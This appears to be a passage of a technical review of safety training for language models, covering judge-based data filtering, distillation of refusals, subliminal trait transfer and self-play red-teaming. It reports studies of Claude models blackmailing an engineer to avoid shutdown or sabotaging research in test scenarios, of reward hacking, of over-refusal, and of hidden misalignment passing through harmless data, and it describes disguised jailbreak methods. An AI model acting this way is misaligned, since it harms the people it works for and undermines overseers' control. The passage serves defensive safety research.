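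Two judges from another model family rechecked a sample of 5,000 replies from Apertus-8B and Llama. They agreed only moderately with the original judge about which replies were harmful, mainly because the original judge was stricter, but they also found a clear drop in attack success. The results support the finished dataset as a whole but cannot show how much the repaired judge contributed, because the team did not train a comparable student on examples selected by the earlier judge.

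### Keeping only the labels two models agree on

In MSafeTemp, the judge checks whether a variant is what the teacher was supposed to write. A judge can also label each example without seeing the teacher's label, and the developer can keep only the examples where the two labels match. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, used this method for a small detector called nokast-secureRAG.

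The detector protects assistants that look up documents before answering. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, hoping the assistant will follow them. The detector reads the user's question together with the retrieved text and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. It needs both because an instruction to delete earlier output is normal in a software manual but out of place in a news article.

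The teacher, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, wrote 5,233 labelled records. The judge, a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model from a different family, relabelled every record. Its labels matched the teacher's on 95.0% of the records, and Rai set the rest aside.

| Set | Written | Agreed | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,994 | 3,835 | 159 (4.0%) |
| Validation | 499 | 479 | 20 (4.0%) |
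| Test | 740 | 659 | 81 (10.9%) |
| Total | 5,233 | 4,973 | 260 (5.0%) |

The student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, trained on the agreed records and learned to write brief reasoning before each label.

The test set lost a larger share because it contained all 120 "flip pairs", which were especially hard cases. In each pair, Rai had put the same sentence into two contexts, one harmless and one hostile. Roughly half of the pairs lost at least one record to disagreements, so around 60 or more of the 81 dropped test records must have come from them. That leaves at most about 20 from the other 500 test records, or 4%, the same rate as in training. Rai considers the flip pairs' labels reliable because of how the pairs were built. If so, most of the dropped test records had correct labels, and the judge got them wrong.

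The filter also removed borderline cases. The teacher wrote 200 suspicious records, and Rai reports that the disagreements were concentrated around this class but doesn't say how many of them the filter removed. Only six remain in the test set. If the original 200 had been spread evenly, the test set would have had about 20, so the filter probably removed most of them.

On the filtered test set, the student labelled 97.4% of records correctly. It caught 99.4% of the malicious records and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. Before training, the same model caught 11.6% of the malicious records, while ProtectAI's public classifier caught 88.8% with 7.0% false alarms. For the flip pairs, however, Rai used the unfiltered records, and the student labelled both halves correctly only 75% of the time. It also labelled only one of the six suspicious records correctly.

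The student can classify most of the filtered test set without comparing the question with the text. When Rai removed the question, the student still caught 98.7% of malicious records, with 3.8% false alarms. Judged by the teacher's labels, the student's accuracy on the whole test set could be anywhere from about 87%, if it was wrong on all 81 dropped records, to 98%.

Agreement cannot show which kinds of attack are missing from the teacher's examples. Rai also tested the detector on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, which mislead an assistant with false facts instead of hidden instructions. The detector caught 0.7% of them, down from 14.3% before training. Rai regards these attacks as outside the detector's purpose, but the 95% agreement rate did not show that it missed nearly all of them.

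### The cost of agreement filters

An agreement filter removes some wrong labels, but it can also remove examples that the models disagree on because the example is hard or the policy is unclear. It doesn't catch mistakes that the models share. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 questions and were wrong on about 9% of them.

Jeon, Medler and colleagues used a much stricter filter than Rai in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026). Seven judges voted on about 563,000 replies from 16 models. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then kept only the replies that either no judge or at least five judges had marked harmful. This removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to about 0.81. A rise was expected because the filter selected for agreement, so it does not by itself show that the remaining labels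 are more accurate.

Agreement was lowest, at 0.095, for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, so the filter probably removed many of them. The smaller of Jeon and colleagues' two main classifiers also did worst on these attacks, missing about half of the harmful replies.

The team then tested the smaller classifier on 42,899 replies to prompts from other benchmarks. Its F1 score was 0.547 on the full set and 0.800 on the subset where the judges agreed strongly. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy labels are the main limit on performance. Noise could explain some of the gap, since they say the test labels describe the prompts, not the replies. But removing hard cases would also raise the score, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

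Such a filter can greatly inflate a judge's score. A judge based on Claude scored about 0.32 on the full test set, because it marked far too many replies as harmful, but 0.999 on the filtered part, which its own votes had helped to select. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) has a milder version of this problem. A vote of three models matched expert labels 97% of the time, but that figure excludes cases in which all three gave different labels.

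A judge can remove too much even without a voting rule. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) varied how much of a small Llama model's training data a judge removed as unsafe. Removing 10% lowered the attack success rate from 38% to 35%, a modest gain given that the starting figure was uncertain by about 1.5 points. Removing more did not help, apparently because the judge had run out of harmful examples and was discarding harmless-looking ones that may have supported safety. A filter that used training gradients, which reflect how an example would change the model, lowered the rate to 30.3% by removing 20% of the data.

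Some developers keep more of the disputed examples. When the judges' consensus contradicts an example's existing label, the filter in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) drops the example only if the judges' confidence is above a threshold.

The Qwen team (2025) labelled training examples for its guard model, Qwen3Guard, as "controversial" when a strict and a loose classifier disagreed about them. The team split the data into two halves and trained a strict and a loose classifier on each, changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples to make them strict or loose. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on.

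A developer who uses Qwen3Guard can treat controversial content as either safe or unsafe, and the better choice depends on the policy. On the ToxicChat test, the 4-billion-parameter version has an F1 score of 82.8 if controversial prompts count as safe and 69.5 if they count as unsafe. On Aegis, it scores 76.3 if they count as safe and 90.8 if they count as unsafe.

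## What the student learns from a fixed set of answers

After filtering, the developer has a fixed set of prompts, each with an answer. The simplest way to use them is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce each answer when it sees the prompt. Written out token by token, the loss that Lee and colleagues give for distillation is

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's t-th token, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token after reading the prompt and the answer so far.

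The loss adds up one term for each token of the teacher's answer, so it depends on the teacher's exact wording as well as its decision. Suppose the teacher declines the disguised burglary request in 40 tokens, and the first five make the refusal clear. The other 35 terms depend on how the teacher phrased the rest. A student that would refuse just as firmly in different words still has a high loss, and training pushes it towards the teacher's phrasing, length and tone. No term measures whether the student understands why the request is harmful. If the teacher did not write the reason down, the student has to infer it from the examples.

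For a guard model that outputs only a label, the sum has one term and the loss depends entirely on the decision. The student has no phrasing to copy, though it can still rely on surface features of the prompt, as Astroware's early classifier did with Chinese. Rai's detector, which writes brief reasoning before its label, falls between a label-only guard model and an assistant. An assistant also starts with many skills and often some earlier safety training, and fine-tuning can weaken both. Losing unrelated skills matters less for a guard model, which can work well without being able to do arithmetic.

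### Refusals with and without reasons

In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Shen, Fu and colleagues kept the attack prompts fixed and varied the answers. Their pipeline, ADVSAFE, starts with 1,000 plain harmful requests. An attacker model rewrites each one until a scorer rates the target model's reply above 8.5 out of 10. DeepSeek-V3.2 serves as attacker, target and scorer. Successful attacks took about three turns on average.

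The same model then acts as the teacher. It is told that the prompt is an attack and has to write reasoning that identifies the harmful aim, explains how the prompt disguises it, and works out how to refuse, followed by a short, polite refusal. The main student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows its average attack success rate on four tests, with Llama Guard as the judge, and its score on the GSM8K mathematics test.

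| Answers used for training | Attack success | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| Refusal only | 62.6% | 82.6% |
| Reasoning without the harmful aim | 33.8% | 85.8% |
| Reasoning without the disguise | 30.1% | 85.2% |
| Reasoning without the defence | 33.6% | 84.3% |
| Full reasoning | 6.7% | 85.4% |

Bare refusals helped little, even though every prompt in the set was an attack that had worked on a much larger model. The answers seem to have mattered more than the prompts. When the team paired the full reasoning with the plain requests instead of the attacks, the average rate was about 14 points higher, at roughly 21%, but this was still far better than pairing the attacks with bare refusals.

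In the same study, DirectRefusal, which puts one fixed line of reasoning before each refusal (roughly, "I should not answer this"), brought the same student down to 27.4% with 1,000 examples, slightly better than any of the versions with a part missing. A likely reason is that the student reasons before it answers, and refusal-only examples don't change that reasoning. Some of the gap between 62.6% and 6.7% may therefore come from including any reasoning at all, and only the rest from its quality. But DirectRefusal also lowered the student's average on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 64.7% to 59.9%, whereas with ADVSAFE the average was 65.2%.

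Training on only 250 examples made the student much safer. Using 500 and then 1,000 examples improved it further on most of the tests, while its GSM8K score stayed level or rose slightly. Of the 1,000 requests, 998 yielded an attack that scored above 8.5, 983 above 9.0 and 978 above 9.5, so the threshold for a successful attack made little difference to the number of prompts. Shen and colleagues chose 8.5 because a lower threshold might admit replies that were only partly harmful. They did not train a student on the set from each threshold, so the threshold's effect on the student is unknown.

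All 1,000 training prompts are harmful, so the student never sees an analysis that concludes a suspicious-looking prompt is fine. The tests cover harm and general ability but not over-refusal, so a student could have done well on them by treating every unusual prompt as harmful. The ablation also used the student that improved most. On HarmBench, one of the four tests, the success rate of attacks against that student fell from 79.8% to 14.3%, but attacks still succeeded 42% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter student trained on the same data.

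The choice of teacher mattered too. With reasoning from Qwen3-235B, the main student's average rate was 26.0%, and with its own reasoning it was 62.1%. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the weakest teacher had produced the safest student, but that teacher's task was to describe pictures, and explaining how an attack works probably takes more ability. The DeepSeek teacher also had the advantage of a familiar style, since the student had learned to reason from an earlier DeepSeek model. Shen and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in style may explain why some Qwen3 students lost ability. The smallest fell from 72.9% to 62.5% on GSM8K.

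### Demonstrations close to the test

Anthropic found a similar pattern with a different kind of misbehaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions on their own initiative in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Their tests gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

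The team first had Claude write many scenarios much like the tests, used a judge to keep only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained on about 10,000 of them. The rate fell only to 15%, although every example showed the right decision in nearly the same situation.

Next, the team generated the answers with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant in the transcripts still declined the bait but discussed its ethical reasons more often. The best instructions lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

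In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Nearly all of the benefit depended on the last step of the pipeline, in which Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Leaving out an earlier step, which revised the prompts, raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

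Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Their evidence is consistent with this, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in ways other than adding reasons, and the team does not claim to understand fully why its methods work. The reasons were also part of the visible answer, because the team had switched off the model's separate thinking, whereas in ADVSAFE they were in the thinking.

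Training on data close to the test can also improve the score without improving the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The model trained on difficult advice also did better on a broad automated assessment than the models trained on the scenarios.

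More varied training prompts also helped. In a reinforcement learning experiment, where the model learns from scores on its own replies, the team kept the harmful user requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools that were of no use for the requests. Scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved slightly but significantly faster. Anthropic's earlier safety training had been almost entirely plain chat, and the team thinks this is largely why the older models misbehaved when they acted as agents.

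### When imitation makes a student less safe

Imitating good answers can also make a student less safe. In SEAS, training on the first round's safe replies by imitation alone raised the attack success rate. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* examines a clearer case. The teacher, o1-mini, gave harmful replies to only 3.1% of the test prompts, fewer than any of the three students. No judge filtered its answers before they entered the training set. Six of the ten test languages were missing from the training data.

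The table gives the attack success rate before training, after training on all the answers, and after a repair in which the researchers kept only simple refusals.

| Student | Before | All answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The finding that the students became less safe is well supported only for Gemma and Qwen, although the study describes all three this way. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, but Llama's increase was not statistically significant. Llama gave fewer safe replies, mainly because more of its replies were incoherent or irrelevant. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

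The main runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Gemma still reached 19.8% when the researchers trained all its weights, so LoRA was not the cause.

They propose three causes that may reinforce one another. First, many of o1-mini's answers were not plain refusals. A judge model classed 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which stay safe but engage with a sensitive subject, for example by discussing controversial history or handling an unsafe role-play. A student that copies such answers may learn to engage without learning where the teacher stops. Second, distillation may amplify the teacher's small weaknesses. The third cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites what the student already knew, including its earlier safety training.

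The repair, which kept only simple refusals, supports the explanation about boundary answers. Llama and Qwen became safer than at the start, and Gemma's attack success rose less than half as much as before the repair. But the repair also removed the tenth or so of answers that the judge had put in neither group, and some of those may have been harmful. Training only on refusals would also probably lower attack success, whatever was wrong with the other answers. The main results include no over-refusal test, so they don't show whether the repaired models refuse more harmless requests.

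The mathematics scores support the forgetting explanation. All three students lost between 4.6 and 7.8 points on GSM8K, and the repair barely helped. Llama scored 70.4% before training, 62.6% after training on all the answers and 61.5% after training on simple refusals. The study did not directly test whether the teacher's weaknesses were amplified.

These results seem to conflict with ADVSAFE and Anthropic's work, where richer answers were better. The reason may be that o1-mini's richer answers showed careful behaviour without the reasoning behind it, which OpenAI hides. ADVSAFE's answers were richer only in their reasoning, and each still ended in a clear refusal. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by adding explanations to the boundary answers and training the same students again.

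### Traits that pass through harmless data

In all of these cases, a person reading the answers could see what the student was copying. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also pick up a trait from data that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train the student on the rest, without the system prompt. The student then tends to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

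Cloud and colleagues found that the student acquired the teacher's trait when both started from the same base model, but not when their starting points were independent. Their mathematical explanation treats a teacher with a new trait as the base model plus a small change to its weights. Under suitable conditions, if a copy of the base model learns to match the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated inputs, each training step moves its weights in a direction aligned with that change. A student that starts from different weights lacks this alignment.

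Later work suggests that transfer does not strictly require a shared base model, although sharing one makes a large difference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with many small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Some transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

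The effect is also inconsistent. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a complex belief such as AI being superior to humans. Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on adapters of a suitable size and disappears when all the weights are trained.

Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. They tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapters transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights also transferred the preference when the student had far more data. This matters for safety training because small adapters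 are common there, and both ADVSAFE and the multilingual study use them.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi et al., 2026) measured how much unsafe behaviour can pass from teacher to student through harmless data. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in their internal activations. The team weakened refusal in a teacher by pushing its activations away from that direction, at five strengths. Each weakened teacher answered harmless prompts drawn from a pool of 1,000, and a student from the same model was trained on the answers. A control student was trained on the normal teacher's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 then judged how all the models responded to 100 harmful requests.

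The transfer ratio compares the student's decline with the teacher's:

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate)

The rates are attack success rates. A τ of 0 means none of the teacher's decline reached the student, and a τ of 1 means all of it did. The table omits the weakest setting because the teachers had hardly changed, which made the ratios unreliable.

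| Strength | Llama-2-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama τ | Qwen τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had almost stopped refusing. The Qwen student became steadily less safe, and at the strongest setting it complied with 60% of harmful requests, even though it was trained only on answers to harmless ones.

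With only 100 test prompts, the smaller differences are uncertain. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, so König and colleagues consider the 0.25 at the previous setting more reliable. They did not try pushing the activations in a random direction, which would have shown whether any disturbance of the teacher has a similar effect. They removed only repetitive or failed answers, so a careful reader might have found signs of the change in the rest. Each student also had the same base model as its teacher, which is when transfer is strongest.

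### What this means for filters

A judge that reads one example at a time checks whether that example is harmful. In the number experiments, it may have nothing to find, because the signal can lie in how often numbers occur across the whole dataset. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order and no connection to their prompts. They still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Removing a few suspicious lists would hardly change the frequencies.

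A filter has more to detect in ordinary text. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions, and a judge that is told the preference removes any answer with even a subtle sign of it. The preference still reaches students, including some from other model families, so using a different base model does not guarantee safety when the data is ordinary text. According to Feng and colleagues, however, follow-up work found that the remaining answers did contain faint traces of the preference, which people and judge models could often identify. A better filter might catch some of these.

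The risk extends beyond preferences. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Developers therefore need to know which model wrote the data and to test the student, as well as reading the examples. One case to watch is a teacher that does not refuse, such as a helpful-only model used to write attacks. If it also writes ordinary answers for an assistant built on the same base model, the setup resembles the one König and colleagues tested. Training a control student on a normal teacher's answers to the same prompts would show how much of any decline comes from the teacher.

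Such tests can miss a trait if their setting differs from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, one version of the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

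## Training attacker and defender together under a judge

The students in the last section learned from answers that existed before training began. Such a data set teaches the student less as it improves, and little once it handles every prompt correctly. The student may also have learned to recognise those particular attacks rather than the harmful aims behind them. In SEAS, for example, the final defender rarely failed against the first attacker but usually failed against an attacker that had kept training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI. Collections of attacks from people, prompted models or real users are limited in size, so models quickly overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

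Self-play replaces a fixed set of attacks with an attacker that trains alongside the defender. SEAS retrained its models between large batches, but newer systems generate new attacks at every training step.

### One training round

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built a system of this kind called Self-RedTeam. A single language model plays both attacker and defender, under different instructions. One round goes as follows:

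1. The system draws a seed prompt. It may be harmful, like the burglary question, or harmless, like the question about a jammed front door.
2. The attacker reasons in private and rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should stay harmful but look innocent, and a harmless seed should stay harmless but look suspicious.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons in private, then replies.
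4. The judge, a guard model called WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. Ordinary code turns these labels into a reward for each role.
6. The system updates the model's weights and starts again with new seeds.

Half of the seeds skip the second step and go straight to the defender, so that it also practises on plain requests.

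The update is a form of reinforcement learning. For the token at position t of an output, the training signal starts as

Aₜ = R − β Σ log(p(yᵢ) / p₀(yᵢ))

where R is the reward for the whole output, p is the probability that the model now gives to a token, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and the sum runs from position t to the end. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour, with β set to 0.01. The system then subtracts the average signal and divides by the spread, separately for attacker and defender outputs. Outputs that did better than average for their role become more likely, and the others less likely. Liu and colleagues found this separation critical, because a single set of weights has to learn from opposite rewards.

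Other systems change the training schedule to keep the two sides balanced. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) updates the attacker twice for every defender update, and trains the defender only when the attacker has produced at least four successful pairs. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each harmful behaviour and learns from the differences in their outcomes, so a group in which all 16 succeed or all 16 fail has no effect. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker in advance so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start.

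### The objective and the rewards

In its idealised form, the game has one score, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[r(x, y)]

Here x is the attacker's prompt, y is the defender's reply, r is the judge's score from −1 to 1, and E is the average over many rounds. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

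Self-RedTeam gives the defender the sum of two rewards and gives the attacker the negative of that sum. The first reward is a for a harmless reply and −a for a harmful one. The second is b for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and −b for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one.

| Rewritten prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | a + b | −a − b |
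| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | a − b | b − a |
| Harmful | Harmful | −a − b | a + b |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | a + b | −a − b |
| Harmless | Refusal | a − b | b − a |
| Harmless | Harmful | b − a | a − b |

Including harmless prompts discourages the defender from refusing everything. It also trains the attacker to write harmless prompts that look convincingly harmful, since the attacker scores higher when the defender wrongly refuses one.

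The second row is less attractive. Suppose the defender responds to the disguised burglary request by writing the scene without the method. If the judge doesn't count this as a refusal, the defender gets a lower reward than it would for a bare "I can't help with that".

Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format and a penalty for breaking it. The attacker has another reward for keeping the seed's class, so that harmful seeds stay harmful and harmless ones stay harmless. This check compares only the class, so a burglary seed could turn into a request about fraud and still pass. *CHASE* (2026) is stricter. It multiplies a score for getting past the defender by a score for keeping the seed's intent, so an attack that loses the intent earns nothing. When rewards are added instead, a large gain on one part can make up for a loss on the other.

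### Gains over training on fixed prompts

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 at three sizes (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, and an "abliterated" version of the Llama model, which has lost nearly all its tendency to refuse. For comparison, they trained the same models by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first four columns give attack success on disguised harmful prompts, and the last gives the share of harmless look-alikes from WildJailbreak that the model answered.

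| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed prompts | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

Training for both versions also included ordinary helpful answers written by the original model. Without these answers, self-play made the model even safer, but its win rate against GPT-4o in a test of chat quality fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With them, the win rate was 38.1%.

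Liu and colleagues report an average additional safety improvement of 17.33% over fixed prompts for this model. The advantage is largest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. Self-play beat fixed prompts in all five models on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but in only three on HarmBench and only in the abliterated Llama on DAN.

The comparison also changes more than one variable. The fixed set apparently contained only plain requests, while the self-play defender also saw disguised ones and had about 50% more training examples in total. Some of the gain may come from training on disguised prompts, which an attacker that never improves could also supply.

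The paper's headline reduction of up to 95% matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests, where its failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Stronger attacks still worked much of the time. Against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, Qwen2.5-14B's failure rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

Private reasoning greatly reduced over-refusal in Llama. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the trained model answered only 52.8% of the harmless look-alikes, compared with 85.2% with reasoning and 93.6% with both reasoning and the extra practice on helpful answers. For the abliterated Llama, training cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 99.1% to 24.0%, but the model also began to refuse about a fifth of the look-alikes.

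### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the game's Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more, with a bare refusal scoring zero, then at equilibrium the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender would give an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1, so the equilibrium score can't be higher than −1. But the defender could do better by refusing everything, which scores at least zero, so the pair was not at equilibrium.

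"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model. If that model consistently misses one kind of harm, a defender that commits it freely can still be at equilibrium, and all its replies count as safe under the theorem. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gains held up when judges not used in training scored the replies, but these tests can't show that the defender is safe on every possible prompt.

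The proof also requires refusal to be a reliable fallback. In the rewards Self-RedTeam actually uses, refusing a harmless prompt lowers the defender's score by b. The argument still works if a is larger than b, because refusing everything then guarantees a positive score of at least a − b, while an unsafe reply scores below zero on harmful and harmless prompts alike. With a smaller a, a harmful reply could score higher than a needless refusal.

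The proof also assumes that the reply to each prompt is fixed, whereas language models usually sample their replies. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. If a good safe reply scores 1 and an unsafe reply scores −1, a defender that gives nine good safe replies and one unsafe reply to a prompt averages 0.8. The attacker gains nothing by sending that prompt if other prompts produce lower average scores, so training may never correct the fault.

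Liu and colleagues make clear that the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. *DACE* reports that in practice attackers settle on a few tactics and defenders forget attacks they once resisted. A model that still fails on 37% of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts is plainly some way from equilibrium. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for training both sides, but it gives little assurance about any resulting model.

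### One model or two

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, dispute several of these choices. Their system, AdvGame, came out of Meta in December 2025. They argue that the same weights should not serve as both attacker and defender, because the two goals become entangled. In their view, a model that can write harmful attacks under the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. The conflict can also make the attacker refuse to write attacks. Llama-3.1-8B did refuse in their experiments, so they used an abliterated copy as the attacker and trained the ordinary model only as the defender.

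AdvGame also rejects the zero-sum reward. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The attacker is therefore not rewarded for gibberish and has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

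The third change is to the judge. AdvGame's attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender gives two replies to each version. The judge compares the outputs in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, on the grounds that language models are better at choosing between two replies than at giving consistent scores. An attack that changes the seed's meaning always loses to one that keeps it. For a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, the defender's loss is

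−log σ(β [log(p(y₊) / p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋) / p₀(y₋))])

where p and p₀ are again the current and original models' probabilities, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred reply, relative to where it started, by more than that of the rejected one.

The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the final judge. The last three rows each change one feature of the full system.

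| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with numeric rewards (GRPO) | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

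AdvGame is clearly the safer system on these tests, but this is weaker evidence against sharing weights than it appears, because no comparison changes only the sharing. The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it both separates the attacker and defender models and drops the zero-sum reward. It does much better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak and slightly better on the other two tests.

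Pairwise judging has more direct support. When the judge scored replies one at a time, the rewards during training were better but the final test results were worse. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, though they don't claim that pairwise judges will always do better. The largest effect came from weight averaging, which has little to do with the dispute. AdvGame generates its training examples using a running average of the model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Without it, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%.

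The row with the untrained attacker helps address the doubt about Liu and colleagues' comparison, because here the defender saw rewritten prompts whether or not the attacker was trained. Training the attacker made almost no difference on HarmBench but halved the failures on WildJailbreak. An improving attacker therefore helps, though less than the judge or the averaging.

AdvGame makes the defender safer but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the defender answered fell from 100% to 94.4% on Qwen and from 98.8% to 69.9% on Llama, although Paulus and colleagues describe the overall decrease as slight. Their comparison with Self-RedTeam is less reliable on Llama because they had to train their own copy. That copy answered 72.8% of these prompts, while Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for theirs.

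However, sharing weights needs less memory, and a shared model can reach low attack success rates. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains one model in both roles. A judge gives each reply a score S from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), which becomes a reward of (S − 1)/4 for the attacker and (5 − S)/4 for the defender. The system stores failures of either role and replays them until the model handles them, prioritizing those with low rewards and those it has rarely revisited. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rates of six kinds of attack ranged from 38.6% to 94.5% before training and were at most 3.0% afterwards. But all 5,000 training goals were harmful, and the reward has no term for answering harmless requests, so a defender that refused everything would get a perfect score.

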